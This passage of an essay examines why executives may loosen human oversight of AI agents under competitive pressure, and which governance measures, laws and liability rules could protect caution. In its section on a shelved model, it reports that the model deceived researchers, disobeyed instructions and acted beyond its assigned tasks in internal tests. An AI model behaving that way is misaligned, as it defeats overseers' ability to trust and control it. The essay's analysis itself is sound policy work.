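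Jeffrey Zwiebel reached a related conclusion in *Corporate Conservatism and Relative Compensation* (1995). A board can judge its CEO more accurately when competitors use the same methods, because luck that affects everyone cancels out. A CEO who tries a different method, even a better one, is harder to judge. That uncertainty is dangerous for a CEO whose reputation is good enough to keep the job unless something looks wrong. In Zwiebel's model, most managers therefore stay with the usual method. Only the very best, who are safe anyway, and the very worst, who have little to lose, depart from it.

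Under both theories, managers tend to do what is normal in their industry, which doesn't always mean rushing. As long as most companies require a person to approve an agent's important actions, a CEO who drops that requirement risks failing alone. If most competitors drop it, keeping it becomes the unusual choice.

Expectations could help shift an industry from one norm to the other. Jedlička discusses self-fulfilling prophecies, such as a false rumor that a bank is failing, which leads customers to withdraw their money until it does fail. If enough executives believe that caution will cost them their jobs, they may all loosen their controls. Even an executive who did not share the belief would then have more reason to fear falling behind, because competitors would be much less cautious.

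### A CEO's calculation

A CEO who cared only about keeping the job would compare two risks. Caution is the more dangerous choice for the CEO if:

added chance of removal for lagging > added chance of a serious failure from rushing × chance of removal after it

The table shows four cases. All the inputs are illustrative, and it uses yearly chances of removal for lagging, a serious failure, and removal for rushing.

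| Case | Removal for lagging | Serious failure | Removal after a failure | Removal for rushing | Safer for the CEO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | Rushing |
| Failures are more common | 1% | 3% | 50% | 1.5% | Caution |
| Competitors are cautious too | 0.3% | 1% | 50% | 0.5% | Caution |
| Failures are more common, but competitors also rush | 1% | 3% | 20% | 0.6% | Rushing |

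In the starting case, the pressure stops overriding caution when the chance of a serious failure reaches 2% a year (1% ÷ 50%). If boards are more forgiving when competitors have taken the same risk, and remove only 20% of CEOs after a failure, the threshold rises to 5%.

The technology is equally dangerous in the second and fourth cases, but the safer choice for the CEO is different. When everyone rushes, more companies could have an accident, and each CEO has less to fear from an accident. The calculation counts harm to people outside the company only where it makes the board more likely to act.

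Researchers have not measured any of these inputs for AI agents. A penalty of 1% for lagging is plausible if caution noticeably hurts results. In Jenter and Lewellen's data, CEOs of the worst-performing tenth of companies left about 7 percentage points more often than the average CEO. If lagging raised a company's chance of falling into that tenth by 14 percentage points, the CEO's risk of leaving would rise by about 1 point (0.14 × 7 ≈ 1). But if AI lowers profits at first, the CEO of a slow company might face no penalty.

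### Pace, scope and autonomy

A company makes at least three decisions about AI agents, though the discussion so far has treated caution as one choice between rushing and holding back. An insurer, for example, decides when agents will start handling claims (pace), whether they will handle only car repairs or medical claims as well (scope), and whether they may send payments or only recommend them (autonomy).

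Investors can usually find out whether a company uses agents, because companies like to announce it, but they can rarely find out what the agents are allowed to do without approval. Yu and colleagues' scores, for instance, measure how widely a company uses AI, not which decisions it has handed over. An activist who complains about slowness is therefore likely to focus on how quickly or widely the company adopts agents. A CEO could satisfy that activist by introducing agents promptly across the company while still requiring a person to approve payments.

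This restraint would still cost money and reduce the company's profits, even if the accounts didn't show why. If an agent proposes 1,000 software changes a week and each takes 15 minutes to review, reviewing them all would take 250 hours a week, or about six full-time employees. Reviewing only the riskiest tenth would take 25 hours. The pressure to give agents more autonomy therefore depends largely on whether a company can tell which actions are risky.

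Secrecy also removes a possible reward for caution, because customers of a bank or insurer seldom know how closely it supervises its AI agents. Airline passengers, by contrast, hear about crashes and can avoid the airline. A company that stops requiring approval for its agents' actions saves money immediately, and outsiders may not find out until after an accident.

### What companies are doing with agents

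The use of agents is growing, mainly at large companies. In a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 40% of respondents from organizations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*). Among smaller organizations, the figure stayed at 22%. About two in ten of all respondents were scaling agents that write software.

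Companies seem less willing to let AI agents act alone. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports on surveys of organizations that deploy autonomous agents. In July 2026, 75% of respondents said they already let agents make certain changes to live systems based on automated tests, without human review, or were preparing to allow it within a year. In August, 56% said so.

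A fall of 19 points in a month is suspiciously large, and the two surveys may have reached different kinds of companies. The question also combines companies' current practices with their plans, and even the lower figure is a majority. But the result does not support the idea that competition is already forcing companies to give up oversight. It also suggests that companies' use of agents and the autonomy they give them can move in different directions.

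The reasons for holding back appear to be practical. Tinkoff and colleagues found that operating costs limited the use of AI at about 20% of organizations. Plumb points to gaps in the systems companies use to judge whether an agent is reliable. Companies are still spending money to improve these systems. If the systems get better, companies may allow agents more autonomy without accepting more risk.

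There is also little sign yet of the profit gap that the selection argument requires. In the McKinsey survey, 37% of respondents said AI had affected their organization's operating profit at all, about the same as a year earlier, and only about 6% reported a large effect. The growth in agents also came from large companies, whereas Dosi and colleagues found that selection was stronger among smaller ones. That growth may reflect large companies having more money and staff to spend on agents. The survey answers are managers' own estimates, however, and would not yet show an advantage that takes several years to develop.

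### OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

Companies that develop AI face the same choice between speed and caution, and their delays are easier to see. On September 28, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

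OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at handling tasks without human help. But in internal tests, the model did not follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and took actions beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), which draws on a Wall Street Journal report. The New York Times also reported that the model had missed OpenAI's safety standards, according to *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026).

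This is a clear case of a company putting caution ahead of speed in a very competitive industry. It also resembles the domestication that Boudry and Friederich describe, because the developer rejected a system for being deceptive. Such selection works only against deception that tests can detect. Hendrycks warns that an agent can spread by merely appearing useful. Boudry and Friederich reply that an agent would already have to be selfish to hide its selfishness, so deception cannot explain how the selfishness arose. Their reply addresses how selfishness evolves, but it would not help a company whose tests had missed the deception.

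The delay was also short. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reported in *AI #195* (2026) that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November, about a month after OpenAI had planned to launch the model it shelved. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Sam Altman was still its chief executive in late November.

Several things made this delay easier than most. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two other models the week before the decision, so it had new products to sell. Customers would also have had commercial reasons to avoid an agent that deceives people and exceeds its instructions. Altman was less exposed to pressure from investors than most CEOs, because OpenAI's nonprofit foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors in the 2025 restructuring.

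When OpenAI withholds a model, none of its customers can use it, so no customer falls behind another by going without it. But a company that chooses to restrict an agent its competitors already use can fall behind them. OpenAI also did not have to give up a year of sales of a product that customers wanted and its competitors were already selling, which would have been a much harder test of its caution.

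## Governance measures that could protect caution

A CEO deciding how much freedom to give AI agents could lose their job for moving slowly or for rushing into a failure. Governance measures can favor caution by protecting CEOs who move slowly or by increasing the penalties for those who rush into a failure. Some measures apply only to the company that adopts them, while others also bind its competitors.

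Protecting CEOs from dismissal in general does not make caution safer for their jobs than rushing. In the illustrative starting case, a CEO had a 1% yearly chance of removal for lagging and a 0.5% chance for rushing. A measure that halved both would leave 0.5% and 0.25%, so rushing would still be safer. A CEO who already favored caution would have more freedom to act on it, but other CEOs would have no new reason to slow down.

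### Staggered boards and dual-class shares

On a staggered board, usually only a third of the directors face election each year, so a challenger has to win at two annual meetings to gain a majority. This seems to protect CEOs, as Dasgupta and colleagues found when they studied the aftermath of tariff cuts.

Researchers disagree about whether shareholders gain from this protection. Lucian Bebchuk and Alma Cohen found in *The Costs of Entrenched Boards* (2005) that companies with staggered boards had lower market values. But a study summarized in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Staggered Boards and Long-Term Firm Value, Revisited* (2016) compared companies that changed their board structure between 1978 and 2015 with similar companies that did not, and found that adopting a staggered board raised long-term value and removing one lowered it. The study also found that after a 1990 Massachusetts law made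 staggered boards the default for companies incorporated there, the value of those companies rose more than that of matched companies elsewhere.

The published version, *Staggered boards and long-term firm value, revisited* (Cremers, Litov and Sepe, 2017), makes the narrower claim that staggered boards are positively associated with firm value at companies engaged in innovation and at those that depend heavily on customers, employees or partners.

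A third study, described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Settling the Staggered Board Debate* (2017), reproduced both the apparent loss and the apparent gain in a sample of up to 2,961 companies from 1991 to 2013. The loss disappeared when the researchers controlled for companies' other defenses against shareholders, and the gain disappeared when they split the period in two. The method that produced the gain assumes that a company's unmeasured traits stay constant, which is less plausible over 23 years than over half that time. The researchers concluded that staggered boards may help some companies and harm others.

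None of these studies separates deliberate caution from inertia, and a staggered board protects both. The danger is that protected managers will avoid difficult changes, which Bertrand and Mullainathan described as the "quiet life".

Dual-class shares, which give founders or other insiders extra votes, can protect a CEO more completely, as at Snap and Alphabet. Bradford Jordan, Soohyung Kim and Mark Liu found in *Growth Opportunities, Short-Term Market Pressure, and Dual-Class Share Structure* (2016) that dual-class companies face less short-term pressure from investors, and that the structure raises the value of fast-growing companies. But Ronald Masulis, Cong Wang and Fei Xie found in *Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (2009) that the more insiders' votes exceeded their financial stake, the more CEOs earned and the more often they made acquisitions that destroyed value.

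A time limit on the extra votes in dual-class companies could reduce the cost to shareholders. In 2018, Robert Jackson, then an SEC commissioner, compared dual-class companies seven or more years after they had listed. Companies with permanent extra votes traded at a discount to those whose extra votes had a time limit.

AI may itself make boards more protective of CEOs. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2025) models a CEO who can take a problem to either the board or an AI system. Asking the board is risky because it suggests that the CEO could not solve the problem alone. As AI improves, the CEO has less reason to ask. To keep the CEO talking to directors, shareholders choose a friendlier board, which dismisses fewer CEOs. If this theory is right, CEOs will become harder to remove even without new protections, and adding them would increase the risk of keeping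 a CEO who handles AI badly.

### Long-term pay

Pay can reward executives for restraint whose benefits arrive late. The best evidence comes from *Does a Long-Term Orientation Create Value?* (Flammer and Bansal, 2017), a study of 808 shareholder proposals at US companies between 1997 and 2012. The proposals asked for more long-term pay, such as shares that executives cannot sell for several years.

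Companies whose shareholders support such proposals may differ from others in many ways. Flammer and Bansal therefore focused on close votes. Whether a proposal gets 50.1% or 49.9% is nearly a matter of chance, so companies just above and just below the threshold should be alike in other respects. They estimated:

outcome = b × proposal passed + smooth curve in vote share + error

The curve captures any gradual relationship between votes and outcomes, and *b* measures the jump at the threshold. Shares rose by 1.14% more on the day of the meeting if the proposal passed, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Profits dipped at first, but the dip was not statistically significant. Two to four years after the vote, return on assets had risen by 0.9 percentage points. Companies also spent more on R&D.

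Only 65 proposals finished within 5 percentage points of the threshold, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Simple averages of the share price gain range from 0.68% to 2.28%, depending on how close a vote must be to be included. The proposals were also not binding, though long-term pay rose substantially after they passed.

Flammer and Bansal found little evidence that passing a proposal for long-term executive pay changed CEO turnover. Long-term pay therefore seems to reward patience without much affecting executives' risk of being removed for delay. Patient companies are not necessarily cautious, either. After proposals passed, a larger share of companies' patents had either very high or very low impact, which suggests that they took more risks in research.

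A longer holding period does make an accident more likely to cost the CEO money. Suppose a technology has a 2% yearly chance of an accident that halves the share price. The chance of at least one accident is:

over three years: 1 − 0.98³ = 5.9%

over seven years: 1 − 0.98⁷ = 13.2%

A CEO who cannot sell $10 million of shares for three years would expect to lose about $290,000, counting only the first accident. Over seven years, the expected loss would be about $660,000. This incentive can continue after a dismissal if the CEO still has to keep the shares. But three years is increasingly the standard period before US executives fully own their shares, according to Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 U.S. Proxy Season* (2026).

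### Pay for adopting AI

Some boards have begun tying executives' pay to AI adoption, so executives who delay it may earn less. Mercer (2026), a consulting firm, examined 145 S&P 500 companies and found that 14% used an AI measure in annual bonuses and 2% used one in long-term pay. Haggerty, in *AI in Incentive Plans*, found that only 58 of about 2,500 companies included AI in executive pay, and that 12% of the 58, or about seven, used an explicit AI measure. His firm, Pearl Meyer, also gives a count of 65 companies.

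Mercer's 14% is about 20 companies, which is more than Haggerty found with an explicit measure in a sample 17 times as large, so the two firms probably define an explicit measure differently.

The bonus amounts tied to AI adoption are usually small. One industrial company in Haggerty's sample based roughly 5% of its annual incentive plan on AI adoption, which would be about $100,000 for a CEO with a $2 million bonus. According to Corporate Board Member's *The AI Compensation Challenge*, companies generally base 20% to 30% of bonuses on strategic and individual goals, of which AI is only one.

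The choice of goal may matter more than the amount of pay tied to it. Haggerty found that most of these companies reward adoption and preparation for AI rather than financial results, so an executive could earn a bonus for tools that employees hardly use. At the industrial company, the AI measure replaced one for environmental, social and governance goals. *AI as a Performance Metric*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, reports that Ralph Lauren planned a similar replacement.

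A board could also reward executives for caution. One organization in Haggerty's sample judges an executive partly on setting guidelines for AI and managing its risks. Evidence from social and environmental goals is somewhat encouraging. The share of S&P 500 companies that included such goals in executive pay rose from 12% in 2004 to 37% in 2013. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019) found that companies focused more on the long term after adopting these goals, and that their Tobin's q rose. But companies chose when to adopt the goals, so this evidence is weaker than evidence from comparing close votes. Safety is also hard to measure. If a bonus depends on few incidents, managers may report fewer of them.

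### Benefit corporations and trusts

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against that purpose and the interests of others the company affects. This lets them accept lower profits to avoid harming the public. But shareholders normally still elect the directors, so the legal form does little to keep a cautious CEO in office.

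The French food company Danone illustrates the problem. In June 2020 its shareholders voted overwhelmingly to adopt a similar French legal form. Nine months later the board removed the CEO, Emmanuel Faber, after investors complained about the company's performance.

A trust that controls board seats can help protect executives who delay adopting a technology. Anthropic, the AI developer, is a public benefit corporation whose Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect some of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic said in 2023 that it planned for the trust to elect a majority of the board over time. If most directors answer to the trust, investors who dislike a delay cannot replace the board on their own. However, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent.

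Employees and investors can also defeat a board that has full legal control, as happened at OpenAI. In November 2023 the board of OpenAI's nonprofit parent dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, its largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. The dispute was not simply about the pace of AI development, but a trust that tried to slow a company down could meet the same resistance, especially if employees own shares.

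### Directors' legal duties

US directors rarely need to fear liability for moving slowly. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors acted in good faith, on adequate information and in what they believed was the company's interest. A shareholder who cannot rebut that presumption normally loses, even if the decision turned out badly. In *Paramount v. Time* (1989), Delaware's Supreme Court said that directors need not abandon a deliberate long-term plan for a short-term gain to shareholders.

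The business judgment rule gives directors strong protection from lawsuits if they study AI agents and decide to wait, particularly if they record their reasons. But shareholders can still vote them out, and the board can still fire the CEO.

The law is similar in several other countries. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examines common-law countries including Ireland, Australia and the UK, and finds that decisions to adopt AI or hold back are very hard to challenge. But a director could lose this protection by never considering the company's interests, or by hiding an audit's findings about a faulty AI system before the board votes to expand its use. Refusing even to seek advice about AI might breach the separate duty of care, so directors who consider AI and decide to wait are better protected than those who never make a decision.

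US directors also have a duty to monitor serious risks, which encourages caution. Under the *Caremark* doctrine, named after a 1996 Delaware case, they are liable if they make no good-faith effort to set up a monitoring system or knowingly ignore its warnings. For decades such claims almost always failed. In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let one proceed against directors of the ice cream maker Blue Bell, whose board had no system for monitoring food safety before contaminated products killed three people. In 2021 a lower court let a claim over Boeing's 737 MAX proceed, and the directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

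These cases suggest that an airline or hospital using AI agents for safety-critical work should report on them regularly to its board. The reports could reveal problems early and give a cautious CEO evidence to justify a delay. However, the legal standard is low enough that a board can meet it with a working reporting system while still giving agents a great deal of autonomy. Courts are also more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring violations of the law than for taking ordinary business risks.

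### The Senior Managers Regime

Britain goes further by making named executives responsible for particular parts of a financial company. Its Senior Managers Regime began with banks in 2016 and later expanded to insurers and most other financial companies. Regulators must approve each senior manager, who has a written statement of responsibilities. If the company breaks a rule in a manager's area, regulators can punish the manager for not taking reasonable steps to prevent it.

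Personal accountability exposes managers to penalties for a failure even if the board is forgiving, as the fine on TSB's former chief information officer showed. It may also weaken the incentive to take a risk just because competitors are taking it. Managers can't escape responsibility just by pointing to other banks, although common industry practice may affect what counts as reasonable.

About 95% of the companies surveyed in a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority said the regime had improved individual behavior. This is weak evidence, because companies may be reluctant to criticize a rule to the regulator that enforces it. Fines on individuals have been rare. The regime could also lead managers to avoid useful technology, or to collect paperwork that protects them without making the system safer, as happened with the CEO's certification under the US Market Access Rule.

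### Liability and insurance

A company has more reason to be careful if it must pay for the harm it causes to others. Recall the technology that earns a company $10 million a year but has a 2% yearly chance of an accident costing the company $200 million and everyone else $400 million. The company gains an average of $6 million a year if it pays only its own losses. If it must pay for all the harm, it loses on average:

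10 − 0.02 × 600 = −$2 million a year

Liability makes caution more profitable in this example, including for competitors. But it works only if the company can pay. If the company would go bankrupt after losing $300 million, its average liability cost is $6 million a year, and the technology is profitable again.

Liability also does little to protect a cautious CEO whose board judges performance by recent profits, because most years pass without an accident. Insurance can help by turning a rare loss into a regular expense. If an insurer charges $8 million a year to cover harm to others, the company's gain in an accident-free year falls from $10 million to $2 million. A cautious competitor, which pays no premium, then looks only slightly less profitable.

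Insurers have begun to exclude some AI risks. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy language for US insurers, has offered optional exclusions for harm from generative AI in general liability policies. Without coverage, a company faces a larger loss after an accident, which should encourage caution. But it also pays no premium that reflects the risk, so recklessness doesn't reduce its profits until something goes wrong. Victims may also go unpaid. Insurance that required human approval of risky actions would do more to protect a cautious CEO, but insurers have little accident data to help them price it.

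Courts can already hold a company responsible for its AI under ordinary law. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a passenger about C$812 after its chatbot gave wrong information about a fare. A new EU directive will make it easier for individuals to claim compensation for injury, property damage or lost data caused by defective software, including AI. The directive covers products sold after December 9, 2026, and mainly affects manufacturers rather than the businesses that use their products.

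### Investors' voting policies

Large investors have a reason to prefer caution across an industry. A fund that owns shares in every major bank gains little if one bank takes customers from another, and loses if an accident damages confidence in all of them. Kamiya and colleagues found that when a company suffered a cyberattack, its competitors' shares also fell.

Voting policies so far do little to protect cautious executives. Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, added a policy on AI oversight for 2025 under which it may recommend voting against directors if poor oversight of AI has caused material harm to shareholders. This increases the risk to directors after a failure, but it doesn't protect a CEO who slows adoption to avoid one. Shareholders have also asked for more disclosure. At Apple's 2024 annual meeting, a proposal for a report on its use of AI received about 37.5%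 of the vote, a high share for a losing proposal. But investors who know more about a company's AI could demand either more restraint or more speed.

Investors could protect caution by adopting a policy that commits them to support directors who delay a system for a documented safety reason. They would need some way to tell a real safety reason from an excuse.

### AI laws in December 2026

Regulation can reduce the risk that executives will be removed for delaying adoption, by holding every competitor to the same limits. Laws on companies that use AI should do this most directly, but the main ones have not yet taken effect. The laws already in force mostly apply to AI developers.

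| Law | Main target | Main duties | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Developers and users | Human oversight, monitoring, records | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers | Documentation; risk management for the most capable models | In force since August 2025 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Developers and users | Disclosure, records, consumer rights | Due January 1, 2027 |
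| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | Safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Registration, safety frameworks, incident reports | Due January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus independent audits from 2028 | Due at the start of 2027 |

The EU's rules for companies that use high-risk AI, such as systems for hiring or credit decisions, come closest to requiring cautious deployment. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires these companies to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to keep records for at least six months. If they have reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must suspend it and tell the authorities. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue,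 whichever is higher for large companies. Under these rules, a CEO could tell impatient investors that competitors also have to pay for human oversight.

But this protection is narrow and has been delayed. An agent that writes software or orders supplies will usually fall outside the high-risk categories. According to Cooley, the EU published amendments in July 2026 that postponed the rules for most high-risk systems by 16 months, to December 2, 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to August 2, 2028. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Only one had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Some other rules already apply to users, including bans on certain practices and duties to disclose deepfakes.

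Colorado also retreated, replacing its 2024 AI law in May 2026 before the original took effect. The new law covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about consumers, and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that legislators dropped the duty of reasonable care and the annual impact assessments but kept penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies that prepared early for the stricter rules in Europe or Colorado had compliance costs that slower competitors could postpone or avoid, so such frequent changes give CEOs little reason to prepare for the next law.

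The state laws on developers of the most capable AI models focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). A safety framework is a company's published plan for assessing and limiting serious risks. These laws make it harder for a developer to quietly abandon its own promises, but they largely let each developer decide how much risk is acceptable. A cautious developer could still lose business to one with a weaker framework.

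The penalties are also small. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that New York's law covers companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue and requires incident reports within 72 hours. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, or about 0.2% and 0.6% of a year's revenue for the smallest company covered. Damage to a developer's reputation may matter more than the fines.

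The rules may soon change again. A proposed extension of New York's law would require independent audits and might limit developers' computing power (StateScoop, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight*, 2026). A draft federal bill would instead override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). All three states already let developers meet some duties by following equivalent federal standards (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), but Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law when that article was published in September.

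### Comparing the measures

| Measure | How it could protect caution | Strength of evidence | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staggered boards and dual-class shares | Lower the risk of removal for delay, but also after a failure | Moderate on job security; disputed on company value | Protect inertia too |
| Long-term pay | Lets the CEO gain from later results; little effect on removal | Fairly strong on investment and profits; none on AI caution | May encourage risky projects |
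| Pay for AI safety | Offsets pay lost through delay | Indirect, from social and environmental goals | Safety is hard to measure |
| Benefit corporations and trusts | Lower the risk of removal for delay if the trust controls the board | A few cases, with mixed results | Investors and employees can resist |
| Business judgment rule | Protects directors from lawsuits over delay | Strong in law | Does not prevent dismissal |
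| *Caremark* and the Senior Managers Regime | Raise the personal cost of failure | Some court cases and fines; little on behavior | Can produce paperwork instead of safety |
| Liability and insurance | Make failure more costly and can make risk visible in profits | Sound in theory; little AI data | Bankruptcy and exclusions |
| Investors' voting policies | Raise directors' risk after a failure | Weak | Mostly apply after harm |
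| AI laws | Can lower the risk of removal for delay by slowing competitors too | Too new to judge | Narrow, delayed and easy to weaken |

### Agreements between competitors

Antitrust law makes it risky for competitors to agree to slow down together, which might otherwise be the simplest solution to their fear of falling behind each other. US law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade unreasonably, and a promise to delay products or limit their features could count as such an agreement. Companies that break this law risk criminal fines and may have to pay three times the damage they cause.

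Good intentions are a weak defense against an antitrust charge. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Regulators have also pursued companies for agreeing to hold back technology, though in those cases the technology would have benefited the public. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required.

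A company can legally decide on its own to require human approval for its agents' actions, and can publish that policy. Competitors can generally develop safety standards together and share information about dangers if they avoid agreeing on prices, output or release dates. They can ask the Justice Department to review a joint plan in advance. US law also protects companies that jointly ask the government for rules, even rules that would slow the whole industry.

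Investors who own shares in several competitors face a similar limit. In 2024, Texas and other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, accusing them of using their stakes in coal companies to reduce output. A fund that pressed every large AI developer to delay its next model could face the same accusation. Asking each board how it oversees AI carries much less risk.
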